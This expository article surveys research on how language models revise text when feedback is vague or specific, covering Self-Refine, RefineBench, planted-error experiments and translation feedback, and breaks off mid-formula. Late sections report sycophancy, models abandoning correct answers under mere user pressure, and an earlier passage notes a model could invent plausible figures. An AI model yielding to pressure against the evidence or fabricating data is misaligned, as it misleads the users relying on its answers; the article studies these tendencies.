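# How reliably language models revise text when the feedback is vague

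## What vague feedback is and how a revision loop works

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, revise text as well as write it. A user pastes in a cover letter and asks for a stronger one, or reads the chatbot's answer and asks it to try again. Many automated systems also give a model its own draft with an instruction to improve it before anyone sees the result. These requests are often vague. Vague feedback is a request or criticism that leaves out where the fault is, what it is, or what would count as better. For example, a model can learn from "make this stronger" that somebody wants a different text, but hardly anything about how it should differ. Specific feedback names the fault, and often also the fix.

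*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models revise, found that about 10% of 159,134 chatbot queries asked for some refinement of an earlier answer. The queries came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. The count is rough because a small language model sorted the queries, and it covers only English. It also doesn't measure how often feedback is vague, because it includes requests that spell out a change as well as requests that give no hint of what was unsatisfactory. The sorting instructions classed a request as "specified" if it contained even one minor hint, so that group would probably include "Make it more convincing".

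A wider definition of feedback gives a much larger number. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand, message by message. They counted not only plain complaints as feedback but also praise, rephrased requests and questions about missing information. By this definition, more than half of users' messages late in a conversation contained feedback, as did 30 of the 34 second messages in the WildChat part of the sample.

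### What feedback can leave out

Take an invented paragraph about a town library:

> Staying open in the evening has made the town library far more popular. The reading room now closes at nine on weekdays instead of six, and the café serves hot food until eight. Other towns should do the same.

A reader sends it back with the comment "this isn't convincing". The comment is fair, because the draft gives no evidence for its main claim, that the library has become far more popular. It describes the opening times and the hot food but not who came. However, the reader has not pointed to the first sentence, mentioned evidence, or said whether visitor numbers, a quotation from the librarian, or a more modest claim would persuade them.

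So the comment doesn't identify where the problem is, what it is, or what standard the revision should meet. Other comments give some of this information. "The first sentence is weak" gives only the place. "There's no evidence" gives the fault, but the model has to find the sentence that needs evidence. "I want something a sceptical councillor would accept" gives only the standard.

Systems that generate feedback automatically are often designed to supply the details that vague feedback leaves out. In *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to improve research proposals, each piece of feedback includes the offending span of text, a description of the issue, and a corrective edit. A corrective edit settles one case, but it doesn't give the writer a standard for judging other possible edits, including ones the critic never thought of. Research on teaching emphasises such standards. *Evaluation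 of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) summarises a well-known list of seven principles of good feedback, and the first is that feedback should clarify the objectives, criteria and expected standards of good performance.

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) offers one usable test of vagueness, a five-point scale that rates feedback by how firmly it is anchored in the essay. Feedback at the bottom of the scale, such as "This isn't convincing", "could fit almost any essay". A comment can also point in a clear direction and still leave out most of what the writer needs. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which studies whether models can anticipate the edits users will ask for, uses the request "more concrete" as an example. Under its instructions for comparing requests, graders should not treat this as a request to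 add, say, a project name, though the user may well have had the project name in mind.

### Levels of detail

It helps to arrange feedback by how much work it leaves to the model.

| Level | Comment on the library paragraph | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Revise this." | Whether there is a fault at all, then everything below |
| Something is wrong | "This isn't convincing." | Finding the fault and naming it, then everything below |
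| This is the problem | "You give no evidence that the library is more popular." | Choosing a remedy and finding the facts for it |
| Make this change | "After the first sentence, add that weekly visits rose from 310 to 540." | Making the edit without harming the rest |

"This isn't convincing" gives slightly more information than the minimum for its row because it names an effect on the reader, so "This is wrong" would be a purer example.

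In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested nearly the same levels of feedback. They had a model damage good answers in a known way, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model then wrote three comments on each damaged answer: one that explains how to fix it, one that only points out the problem, and one that only states that the answer is wrong. A fourth condition gave no feedback, only a request to improve the answer. Because the experimenters know what was damaged, they can check whether a revision fixes it.

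Real users' feedback does not fit the ladder neatly. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, separates users who tell the model it was wrong and add a correction from those who only say it was wrong, a distinction that roughly fits the ladder. But in the first 300 conversations the researchers labelled by hand, the most frequent kinds of feedback were repeating or rephrasing the request and asking for clarification. A rephrased request may never mention a fault, so the model has to infer it from any difference between the two wordings.

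People also find it hard to get from "something is wrong" to "this is the problem", and researchers on writing studied this difficulty long before language models existed. *Revision* (Guislain, 1988), a review of that research, describes an experiment by Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter with ninety pupils in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades. After each sentence they wrote, the pupils picked one of eleven ready-made evaluations, explained the choice, and then picked one of six remedies. Their evaluations were mostly appropriate, but on average only the eighth-graders could properly explain what was wrong. A later model of revision by John Hayes, Linda Flower and colleagues accordingly separates detection, which may leave the writer with an ill-defined problem, from diagnosis, which makes the problem well defined. One option in the model is simply to redraft or paraphrase the passage.

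### The revision loop

A revision loop is a cycle of draft, feedback and new draft, run once or several times. The feedback may come from a person, a program that runs tests, another model, or the model that wrote the draft. Self-correction means that a model revises its own earlier output, with or without outside help. In unaided self-correction, which research papers usually call "intrinsic", the model gets no outside information about what is wrong.

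The best-known version of the loop is the one that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, proposed. A single model M plays every part, and only the instructions change. There are three sets of these: a prompt for writing (`p_gen`), a prompt for criticising (`p_fb`) and a prompt for rewriting (`p_refine`). With *x* as the task, *y* as a draft and *fb* as the feedback on it, the procedure is:

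```
y[0] = M(p_gen, x)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    fb[t] = M(p_fb, x, y[t])
    if stop(fb[t], t): return y[t]
    y[t+1] = M(p_refine, x, y[0], fb[0], ..., y[t], fb[t])
```

The model writes a first draft, then reads the task and the draft and writes a criticism. If the stop condition is met, the current draft is final. Otherwise the model rewrites the draft and criticizes the new version. When rewriting, it sees all the earlier drafts and criticisms so that it can avoid repeating mistakes. The stop condition can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a high enough score. The experiments allowed at most four rounds. The whole effect comes from the text the model reads, since the procedure does not train or alter the model.

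The method became famous for an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over a single draft, across seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4). Madaan and colleagues tested it on tasks such as rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, replying in a conversation, speeding up computer code and inventing acronyms. The gains varied widely. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 for conversational replies but only from 92.9 to 93.1 for grade-school mathematics, where GPT-3.5 gained nothing. The average also combines different measures. The mathematics scores are percentages of problems solved, while the two conversation scores add up to 100 because they are the shares of comparisons won by the first draft and by the refined reply. The refined reply won about three in four, which is a strong preference but a different kind of gain from solving more problems.

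The loop worked badly on mathematics because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left little to act on in the rewriting step. Where the loop did work, most of the benefit often came early. When the model had to fit up to thirty given concepts into a sentence, its average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. More rounds did not always help. When the model invented acronyms, a new version could improve in one respect and get worse in another.

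Self-Refine is imperfect evidence about vague feedback. No person told the model what was wrong with a given draft, but the prompt asking it to criticise the draft included worked examples of good feedback for each task, written in advance. These were meant to elicit feedback that was "actionable", containing a concrete action likely to improve the output, and "specific", identifying the phrases to change. For conversational replies, the feedback came under headings such as how engaging the reply was and how well it understood the user. The researchers had thus supplied much of the standard, and the model had to find where and how the draft fell short. A user who types "make this better" supplies none of that standard. This difference matters. Actionable, specific feedback beat generic feedback in the researchers' own comparison, and the much newer models in RefineBench gained little over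 five rounds when nobody told them which requirements they had missed.

### Surface edits and content edits

Evaluators have to describe what a revision loop changed before they can judge whether it improved the text. Surface edits change wording, grammar or layout but not content, while content edits add, remove or alter what the text says.

The distinction goes back to a classification that Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published in 1981, after studying how students and professional writers revise. Guislain reproduces it in full. Surface changes are either formal changes, which are copy-edits to things like spelling, punctuation, tense and format, or meaning-preserving changes, which paraphrase. Content edits here are what Faigley and Witte called text-base changes, which alter the meaning. These are macrostructure changes if they would affect a summary of the text and microstructure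 changes if they would not. All of these except formal changes can be made through the same six operations, which include adding, deleting, substituting and reordering. Deleting a word, for example, may tidy a sentence or reverse its meaning, so you can't tell the kind of change from the operation alone.

Later researchers have renamed the categories many times but mostly kept the split between surface changes and changes of meaning. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why writers make edits, gives a simplified version in common use. Surface changes cover fluency and formatting, while changes of meaning cover elaboration (new information), verification (corrected facts or added citations) and simplification. *A Corpus-Based Study of Edit Categories in Featured and Non-Featured Wikipedia Articles* (Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2012) adapted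 Faigley and Witte's scheme to 1,995 Wikipedia edits but, unlike them, treated every insertion or deletion of text as a change of meaning. Its three annotators reached an agreement of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Any percentage of "surface edits" therefore depends somewhat on how a study defines them and who classifies them.

Now for the library paragraph. Here are three revisions that a model might return after "this isn't convincing". One rewords:

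> Longer evening hours have made the town library much more popular. The reading room is now open until nine on weekdays instead of six, and the café serves hot food until eight. Other towns should follow its example.

One deletes the claim:

> The town library's reading room now closes at nine on weekdays instead of six, and the café serves hot food until eight. Other towns should do the same.

And one supplies evidence:

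> Staying open in the evening has made the town library far more popular. Weekly visits rose from 310 to 540 in the six months after the change. The reading room now closes at nine on weekdays instead of six, and the café serves hot food until eight. Other towns should do the same.

The reworded version changes almost every phrase but leaves the claim about popularity unsupported. It may even sound more convincing, which makes improvement harder to measure. The version with the deletion fixes the fault in a narrow sense by removing the unsupported claim, but it also removes the only reason for the recommendation. By Faigley and Witte's test, it is the most drastic of the three revisions, a macrostructure change, because a summary of the paragraph would have to drop its main point. The added evidence is only a microstructure change, because a summary could stay the same. The size of a change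 is a poor guide to its value, for human writers as well. In a study of a hundred high-school seniors that Guislain describes, the most heavily revised essays received ratings from the top of the scale to the bottom.

The version with evidence answers the comment best if its numbers are true. The paragraph does not contain them, but the model could get them from the library's annual report, if the user pasted it in earlier, or from a web search. Without either source, it can honestly ask for the figures, leave a marked gap, or soften the claim to something the paragraph supports. It can also make the numbers up, and a reader who does not know the library could not tell an invented 540 from a real one.

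## Finding what is wrong: results as feedback becomes more specific

A model that receives the comment "this isn't convincing" has to find what is wrong before it can improve the text. Researchers can measure how hard this is by varying how specific the feedback is. If revisions get much better once the feedback identifies the fault, the model could probably have made the edit but had failed to find what needed fixing.

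### RefineBench: unaided and guided revision

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields. Almost half are in mathematics and statistics, and about a third are in law, the humanities and social science. The problems come from the California bar exam, the essay tests of three South Korean universities, a set of Stanford problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

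Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for grading the answer. The average checklist has about ten items, and the model answering the question doesn't see them. The model judge, GPT-4.1, marks each item yes or no. On a sample of answers, its marks agreed with human experts' marks 90% of the time. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement.

The first of the five rounds is the original answer, so a model gets four chances to revise. In the unaided condition, the only instruction is to stop if there is "absolutely nothing left to refine" and otherwise to continue. In the guided condition, the model receives the checklist items that its latest answer failed, reworded as instructions, so "Does the response explain X?" becomes "The response should explain X".

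For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of answers that passed. A number followed by B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | First answer | Unaided, round five | Guided, round two | Guided, round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
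| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Revising without guidance helped very little. Twenty of the 34 models passed fewer problems in round five than in round one, and the largest gain, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 2.6 percentage points. With guidance, every model improved, usually by a lot, and most of the improvement came in the first revision.

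The pass rate can miss partial progress, since an answer that goes from meeting four requirements to meeting nine still fails. The share of individual requirements met does capture that progress, but it followed much the same pattern. Over the five unaided rounds, it went from 64.5% to 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.4%, even though the number of fully correct answers rose. For Llama 4 Maverick, it fell much further, from 47.3% to 37.5%.

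GPT-5 is an exception. Its score rose from 53.4% to 58.6%. It is also odd that GPT-5 passed nearly as many problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro at the start while meeting far fewer individual requirements, and that it reached only 79.0% even with guidance. The experiment limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per response, which may have cut some of GPT-5's answers short, though Lee and colleagues don't test this.

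The guided results also vary more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes commercial models and large open models as reaching near-perfect levels, but only 11 of the 34 models passed more than 90% of problems by round five. Even with guided feedback, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, reached only 64.9%.

### What the models didn't know

Guided feedback tells the model what a good answer must include and that its own answer doesn't yet include it. A further test by Lee and colleagues on two models helps to separate these two kinds of information. They showed each model the entire checklist but did not mark which items its answer had failed, so the model had to find the failed items itself.

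| Percentage of answers that passed | Unaided | Whole checklist | Missed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, round two | 30.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, round five | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, round two | 4.8 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, round five | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

In the first revision, seeing the whole checklist helped models nearly as much as being told which items they had missed, and it helped Llama slightly more. After that, models with the whole checklist soon stopped improving, presumably because they counted requirements as met that GPT-4.1 marked as unmet. Models that were told each round what was still missing kept improving. The biggest obstacle in unaided revision was therefore not having the grader's checklist, and a smaller one was the models' weakness at checking their own work against it.

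Lee and colleagues conclude that models have some ability to refine but struggle to identify what to fix. That is fair, but "identify what to fix" sounds like proofreading, and the task was closer to guessing someone's requirements.

In another test, models received half of the checklist items and had to infer the rest. They accurately addressed the requirements in the feedback but struggled with the others. A reader who mentions only two of a draft's four problems therefore can't count on the model to find the other two.

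Models in the unaided condition could end the process themselves, and on average they did so around the third or fourth round, when most of their answers were still failing. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose to 20.8% with its first revision and then stayed there. Models that continued for longer tended to have lower pass rates, so stopping too early does not seem to explain the low scores. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but did not increase the gains from later rounds.

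DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, gives some idea of what happens in those later rounds. Its working shrank by 69.7% after the first round. On a probability question about throwing balls into three boxes, it at first tried several approaches and doubted its own steps. By the third round it was mostly checking that its existing answer was consistent, and it decided that no substantial changes were needed. The request to refine apparently led it to reread its solution, although it needed to solve the problem again. Between rounds two and three, 19.1% of all checklist items went from met to failed, while 8.1% went from failed to met.

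Law was the one field with clear unaided gains. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to +2.5. GPT-5, by contrast, did poorly in law and well in mathematics. The form of the questions may explain the gains in law. In one bar exam question, a seller backs out of a contract for lakeside land, and the candidate must discuss which remedies the buyer can seek. The reference answer covers restraining orders, an injunction, correction of the contract, a forced sale and several kinds of damages. A model can use general patterns in how such essays are marked to add another remedy, whereas a failed proof has no such obvious next step.

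All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores apply to an older generation of models. The experiment with planted errors used somewhat newer models, and its results look very different.

### Planted errors

As the previous section described, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model damage good answers in known ways and write comments on the damage at three levels of detail. Their main results come from 500 hard questions from real users, on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four damaged versions of each answer: one reversed a cause and its effect, one deleted an essential detail, one swapped a name or number for a plausible wrong one, and one inverted a piece of logic. Human reviewers checked 64 of the 2,000 damaged answers and agreed that 92% of those were now wrong.

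The comments imitate hasty users. If an answer reverses cause and effect, the most detailed comment might be "Other way around, X causes Y". A comment that only points out the problem might be "I think you mixed up cause and effect", and the barest is something like "Wrong" or "Nope". Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the answers. The table gives each model's fix rate, the percentage of faulty answers that it corrected.

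| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| This is the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| This is how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Every extra piece of information helped both models. Gemini 3 Flash improved in small, about equal steps because it found most of the errors without help. Even so, the share of errors it left in place fell by about two thirds, from 13.7% with no feedback to 4.4% with an explanation of the fix.

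Qwen3-8B had more room to improve, and its gains followed a different pattern. Telling it only that an answer was wrong raised its score by ten points, which suggests that it often missed errors because it checked too little or treated the answer as correct by default. The largest increase, about 15 points, came when the feedback included the fix. In many cases, then, the small model couldn't correct an error even after the feedback had identified it.

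A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the explanation of the fix and judged whether each revision had fixed the error. Its judgments matched human ones well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 out of 1, but the human annotators warned that the answers were too long and technical for them to rule out new errors elsewhere.

The middle rows of the table are less certain than the outer ones, because the researchers tested the weaker comments on 100 questions per type of error instead of 500. A more detailed breakdown for Gemini 3 Flash has slightly different averages but the same order: 81.7% with no feedback, 84.9% with "wrong" and 90.9% when the comment named the problem. For swapped causes and effects, however, the bare "wrong" lowered the fix rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. That is a difference of five answers on about 100 questions, so it may be chance, but the model could also have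 responded to "wrong" by changing something that was right. Wrong names and numbers remained the hardest errors to fix. A comment that named the problem, such as "Are you sure about X?", raised their fix rate from 75.0% to 84.4%, while the other three types all reached more than 90%.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for Qwen3-8B. According to the text, the model fixed 42.7% of errors without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback, but the results table lists 49.2% and 80.8%. The paper's other averages, which include creative writing, don't explain the difference, since they are 40.4% and 76.7%. The 49.2% figure is the better one to use here because it covers the same hard questions as the rest of the table. The main finding is the same with all three sets of figures.

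Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, after filtering out complaints that reflected only one user's taste or circumstances. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and in 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 26% and 53%. These numbers are rough because users often don't say what the right answer would be, and the judge's agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24.

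### Why unaided revision succeeds in one experiment and fails in the other

With no feedback, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of planted errors, whereas the best models in RefineBench gained two or three points. This is probably mainly because a careful reader can find a planted error in the text, while a missing requirement may exist only in the grader's list.

Suppose somebody edits the library paragraph from the previous section to say that the reading room now closes at six instead of nine. The opening sentence is about staying open in the evening, so a model can find the contradiction by reading the paragraph. Now suppose the paragraph is unedited, but the reader's checklist includes "mentions what the longer hours cost". Nothing in the paragraph shows that this reader cares about cost, so a model might guess it but could equally add a sentence about parking.

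Some evidence for this explanation comes from the creative writing that Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out of their main results. They damaged answers to 250 creative tasks in the same four ways, but human reviewers found about 40% of a small sample still acceptable. These changes were harder to recognise as faults, since a different name for a character is an error only to someone who has seen the original story. The published averages imply that Gemini 3 Flash restored about 59% of the creative answers unaided, compared with 86% of the answers to hard questions, and that it restored nearly all of the creative answers once the feedback explained the fix.

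Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 could improve its answers unaided on AIME 2024, a set of contest problems it already solved reasonably often, but it gained only 0.8 points on their own benchmark. If a model is capable of solving a problem, it can discover that its numerical answer is wrong by working it out again.

The two experiments differ in other respects, and nobody has measured how much each one contributes:

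- **Whose mistakes they are.** The planted errors sit in otherwise good answers by a strong model. In RefineBench the model revises its own failed attempt at a problem that may be beyond it.
- **The instruction.** The request for an unaided repair in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues tells the model to identify gaps, inaccuracies or shifts of tone, so it implies that there is something to find. The instruction in RefineBench invites the model to stop.
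- **The number of faults.** Claude Opus 4.1 initially missed about a third of the requirements, or three to four on a typical list. If it had an even chance of fixing each one, it would still complete only about one such answer in ten. But the share of individual requirements it met would then have risen from 64.5% to over 80%, and in fact it hardly changed, so strict scoring isn't the main explanation.

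A language model revising unaided has a reasonable chance of catching a contradiction, a reversed condition or a missing step in a set of instructions, but it is much less likely to add what a particular reader wanted and never mentioned.

### Does guided feedback give away the answer?

One objection to RefineBench's guided results is that the feedback consists of the same requirements the judge uses to grade the next answer, so a model might reach 98% by copying them into its response.

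Some of the published checklists give away the answer or the method. One biology question lists eight groups of animals and plants, each with a type of mimicry or camouflage, and asks which three groups match their descriptions. An item on its checklist requires the response to select the right ones, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8", so a model that fails this item receives the answer. In a probability puzzle, a marble jumps at random along a row of bins until it reaches a portal or a torch. The checklist doesn't state the answer, but it includes an instruction to look for stretches of the row where the chance of escape is constant, which is the main insight in the reference solution. In contrast, the checklist for a question that gives the moves of a chess game and asks who played White gives nothing away, because it requires only that the response name the correct player.

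These hints come from how Lee and colleagues made the checklists. For most problems, they told language models to write very detailed items from a reference answer, then reviewed the results by hand. Showing models the whole checklist doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it contains the same hints.

The method can also flag faults that aren't there. One checklist item for an astronomy problem requires the response to begin by recognising the need to relate photon counts to the desired accuracy, but a correct solution might start somewhere else. Experts reviewed the checklists for 100 problems and considered 96.1% of the items appropriate. That leaves 33 doubtful items, and a single failed item is enough to fail an answer. Some of the "errors" that models couldn't find unaided may have been sound choices that differed from the reference.

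In some cases the feedback told the model what to write, so the guided scores don't show that it could have written the better answer just from knowing where the error was. They do show that acting on the feedback takes some skill, since Llama 3.1 8B received similar help and passed only 30% of problems.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because one of their comments identifies the problem without giving the fix. That comment produced about half of the benefit of full feedback for Qwen3-8B and about 70% for Gemini 3 Flash. The separation isn't perfect, since "you mixed up cause and effect" nearly gives the fix, but a substantial part of the benefit seems to come from learning what is wrong.

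The objection also matters less to someone who just wants a better text. A user who complains that an answer doesn't discuss damages reveals part of the marking scheme, but this is appropriate because the user will judge the result.

### Generic feedback and feedback on particular faults

Madaan and colleagues compared types of feedback earlier, in 2023, but in their study the model wrote all the feedback itself. In the standard version of their method, Self-Refine, the model's criticism had to be specific, such as "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop". In a second version the criticism was generic, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". In a third, the model revised repeatedly without any criticism.

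| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did better than generic feedback each time, but the margin varied a great deal. For code and acronyms, generic feedback was only about two points behind. Perhaps "improve the efficiency" is enough when a task has a single clear aim and the model knows the usual ways to achieve it. Details mattered most for reversing sentiment. The order is more informative than the numbers, because the measures differ between tasks (the code score is the percentage of programs that became faster) and the models were ChatGPT and GPT-3.5.

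Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 successful and 35 unsuccessful revisions of code and mathematics by hand. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% of failures occurred because the model carried out good feedback badly. This agrees with the newer experiments that the difficulty lies mostly before the edit, although here choosing a fix was a bigger problem than locating the error. In a third of the successful cases, the model fixed the problem even though the feedback was partly wrong.

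An early test of the least specific feedback possible used math problems. Self-Refine gained almost nothing on its own, but gained more than 5% when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. Some of that gain may have come from the model leaving correct answers alone rather than getting better at finding errors.

One way to get more specific feedback from a model is to ask it for one thing at a time. Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MAF*, argued that a single all-purpose critic gives vague feedback when a draft may contain many kinds of error. They found that when one prompt listed all the kinds of error, the feedback was good on the first few and much worse on the rest. Their system uses a separate critic for each kind, such as missing steps, repetition or irrelevant material, and a code interpreter to report errors in programming syntax. It produced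 relative gains of up to 20% on mathematical problems and up to 18% on logical proofs. Going from 50% to 60% of problems solved, for example, would be a relative gain of 20%.

In one example, a model had to prove from a list of facts that New York State gets the most sunlight in June. Its proof never established that June is a summer month in New York. An all-purpose critic noticed this gap but also objected to a step that used New York's position in the northern hemisphere. In response to that objection, the revision removed the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere, so it stated that June is summer there without giving the reason. With separate critics, the revised proof kept the fact and used it correctly.

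The system of Nathani and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of specificity, because a code interpreter also gives the model reliable information it lacked. An experiment on school essays in *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) has a similar limitation. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments on each aspect of an essay, such as its content or word choice. Small models trained for the task scored the comments on whether they referred to particular parts of the essay, gave advice that a pupil could act on, and fit the official marking criteria. A very small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, then revised each of 300 essays twice, once with the highest-scoring comments and once with the lowest. Education experts preferred the revision made with the higher-scoring comments in 70.3% of cases.

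Specificity is only part of what made those comments better. The experts rated them much higher for faithfulness to the essay (3.62 out of 5 against 1.53), but the gap in usefulness for revision was wider (4.67 against 1.30). A comment can quote the essay accurately without offering useful advice. Even with the low-scoring comments, nearly three in ten comparisons had the opposite result.

Organisation was the only aspect that better comments barely improved. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the marking criteria, which describe good organisation only in broad terms, so the best and worst comments differed little. If the criteria are vague, choosing among comments based on them can't make the feedback much more specific.

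### Detail that gets in the way

So far, more information has nearly always led to better revisions, but Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) found an important exception in a translation experiment, *Feedback as an Interface*. They had seven open models translate sentences from the British and German parliaments, between English and German or into Spanish and Chinese. The same models scored and criticised the translations. The researchers then had each criticism rewritten in a short and a long version, with instructions to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation the same. The short version was a little under half the length of the original criticism, and the long one was about the same length as the original.

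In one example, a German sentence says that heart disease causes more deaths than everything else combined, but the translation says "more than any other single factor". The short feedback gives a score of 75, identifies this phrase and one other as inaccurate, and recommends revising them. The long feedback adds that the translation captures the main idea and that the opening is correct. It also explains what the German words mean and why 75 is a suitable score.

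Translators did better with the short version in all 42 combinations of model and language pair. On an automatic measure of translation quality, revisions averaged 83.30 with short feedback and 80.67 with long feedback. But the original translations averaged 83.46. Short feedback was better mainly in the sense that it did less damage. (The average for the originals covers a larger set of translations, so the difference of 0.16 doesn't mean much.)

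The experiment measured translation quality, not how closely the models followed the feedback, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may draw attention to several possible targets for revision, or that short feedback resembles the direct instructions that models learn to follow in training. Length alone does not seem to explain the difference, because it had almost no relation to quality within either the short or the long comments. Rewriting the feedback probably did some harm too. When the researchers had a model rewrite feedback while keeping it close to the original wording, the translations scored 1.87 points lower than with the original feedback. In a separate test, critics wrote short or long feedback directly, without rewriting, and the advantage of short feedback shrank to 1.15 points.

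Nathani and colleagues also found that the small open models of 2023 often failed to follow long feedback. When the researchers passed on only the parts that pointed to a problem, the models were less distracted.

These results don't favour vague feedback, because short comments can still be specific. The short comments about heart disease identify the two faulty phrases and include what to do about them. Most of what they omit is praise and explanation. Similarly, "You give no evidence that the library is more popular" is short but far more specific than a long paragraph about the importance of being convincing.

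Specific feedback can make translations worse when it is unnecessary. When models were given their translations back and produced a second version without any criticism, quality rose by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700. With the critics' full feedback, the average score fell from 83.46 to 82.13, and to 81.40 when each model criticized its own translations. The weakest translators sometimes benefited from another model's criticism, but the stronger ones tended to change sentences that were already good, even though the instructions allowed them to leave a translation as it was.

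## Deciding whether to change anything: errors fixed and errors introduced

A model that changes good sentences along with bad ones can make a text worse overall even if it corrects some errors. It first has to decide whether anything needs changing, and vague feedback gives it little help. Suppose the library paragraph correctly says that the reading room closes at nine, and a reader asks only, "Are you sure about the opening hours?" The reader may have seen an old sign or may just want reassurance, but a model that takes the question as a sign of an error may change nine to eight.

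### A complaint as evidence

A model can reasonably treat a complaint as evidence that its answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user complains about 12 of the 20 wrong answers but only 8 of the 80 right ones. The user complains about 20 answers in all, and 8 of those are right, so a complaint lowers the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 40%. If the user complained about right and wrong answers equally often, the chance would stay at 80%. A model usually can't tell which kind of user it has. Even a discerning user's complaint doesn't reveal the right answer, so the original, at 40%, may still be more likely to be right than any single alternative.

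*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give disagreement the right weight. The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told it a second, fictitious model's answer and supposed accuracy. They used this information to calculate how far an ideal reasoner's confidence would move. The confidence of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have after disagreement, but 1.1 times as far after agreement.

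Those ratios come from trials that hid the model's first answer from it. When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed that answer in 39% of cases after opposing advice, instead of 85%, and never changed it without advice. A model in a revision loop can normally see its draft, so it may both hold on to a draft that nobody has criticised and overreact to criticism.

A common explanation for giving way is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly in training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this explanation on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models by adding to multiple-choice questions a claim that one wrong option was correct, and varying who made the claim. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as experts,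 far more often than the user. It also made little difference whether the models expected the user or only an independent grader to see the answer. Pleasing the user therefore seems to be a small part of the explanation, at least for factual questions.

In a test where half the claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 resisted bad suggestions better than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many good corrections. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a source described as trustworthy took the same position, the figures were 27% and 98%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure messages, which only express disagreement, from evidence messages, which add information. Ideally a model would resist pressure and respond to evidence. Vague feedback is mostly pressure, although it carries some evidence when it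 comes from a discerning user.

### Counting what a revision fixes and breaks

Whether revision pays depends on how good the answers were to begin with. Let *a* be the accuracy before revision, *k* the share of correct answers that the revision keeps, and *f* the fix rate. Correct answers after revision can come from only two places. Some were correct already and survived, which gives *a* × *k*, and the others were wrong and the model corrected them, which gives (1 − *a*) × *f*. So:

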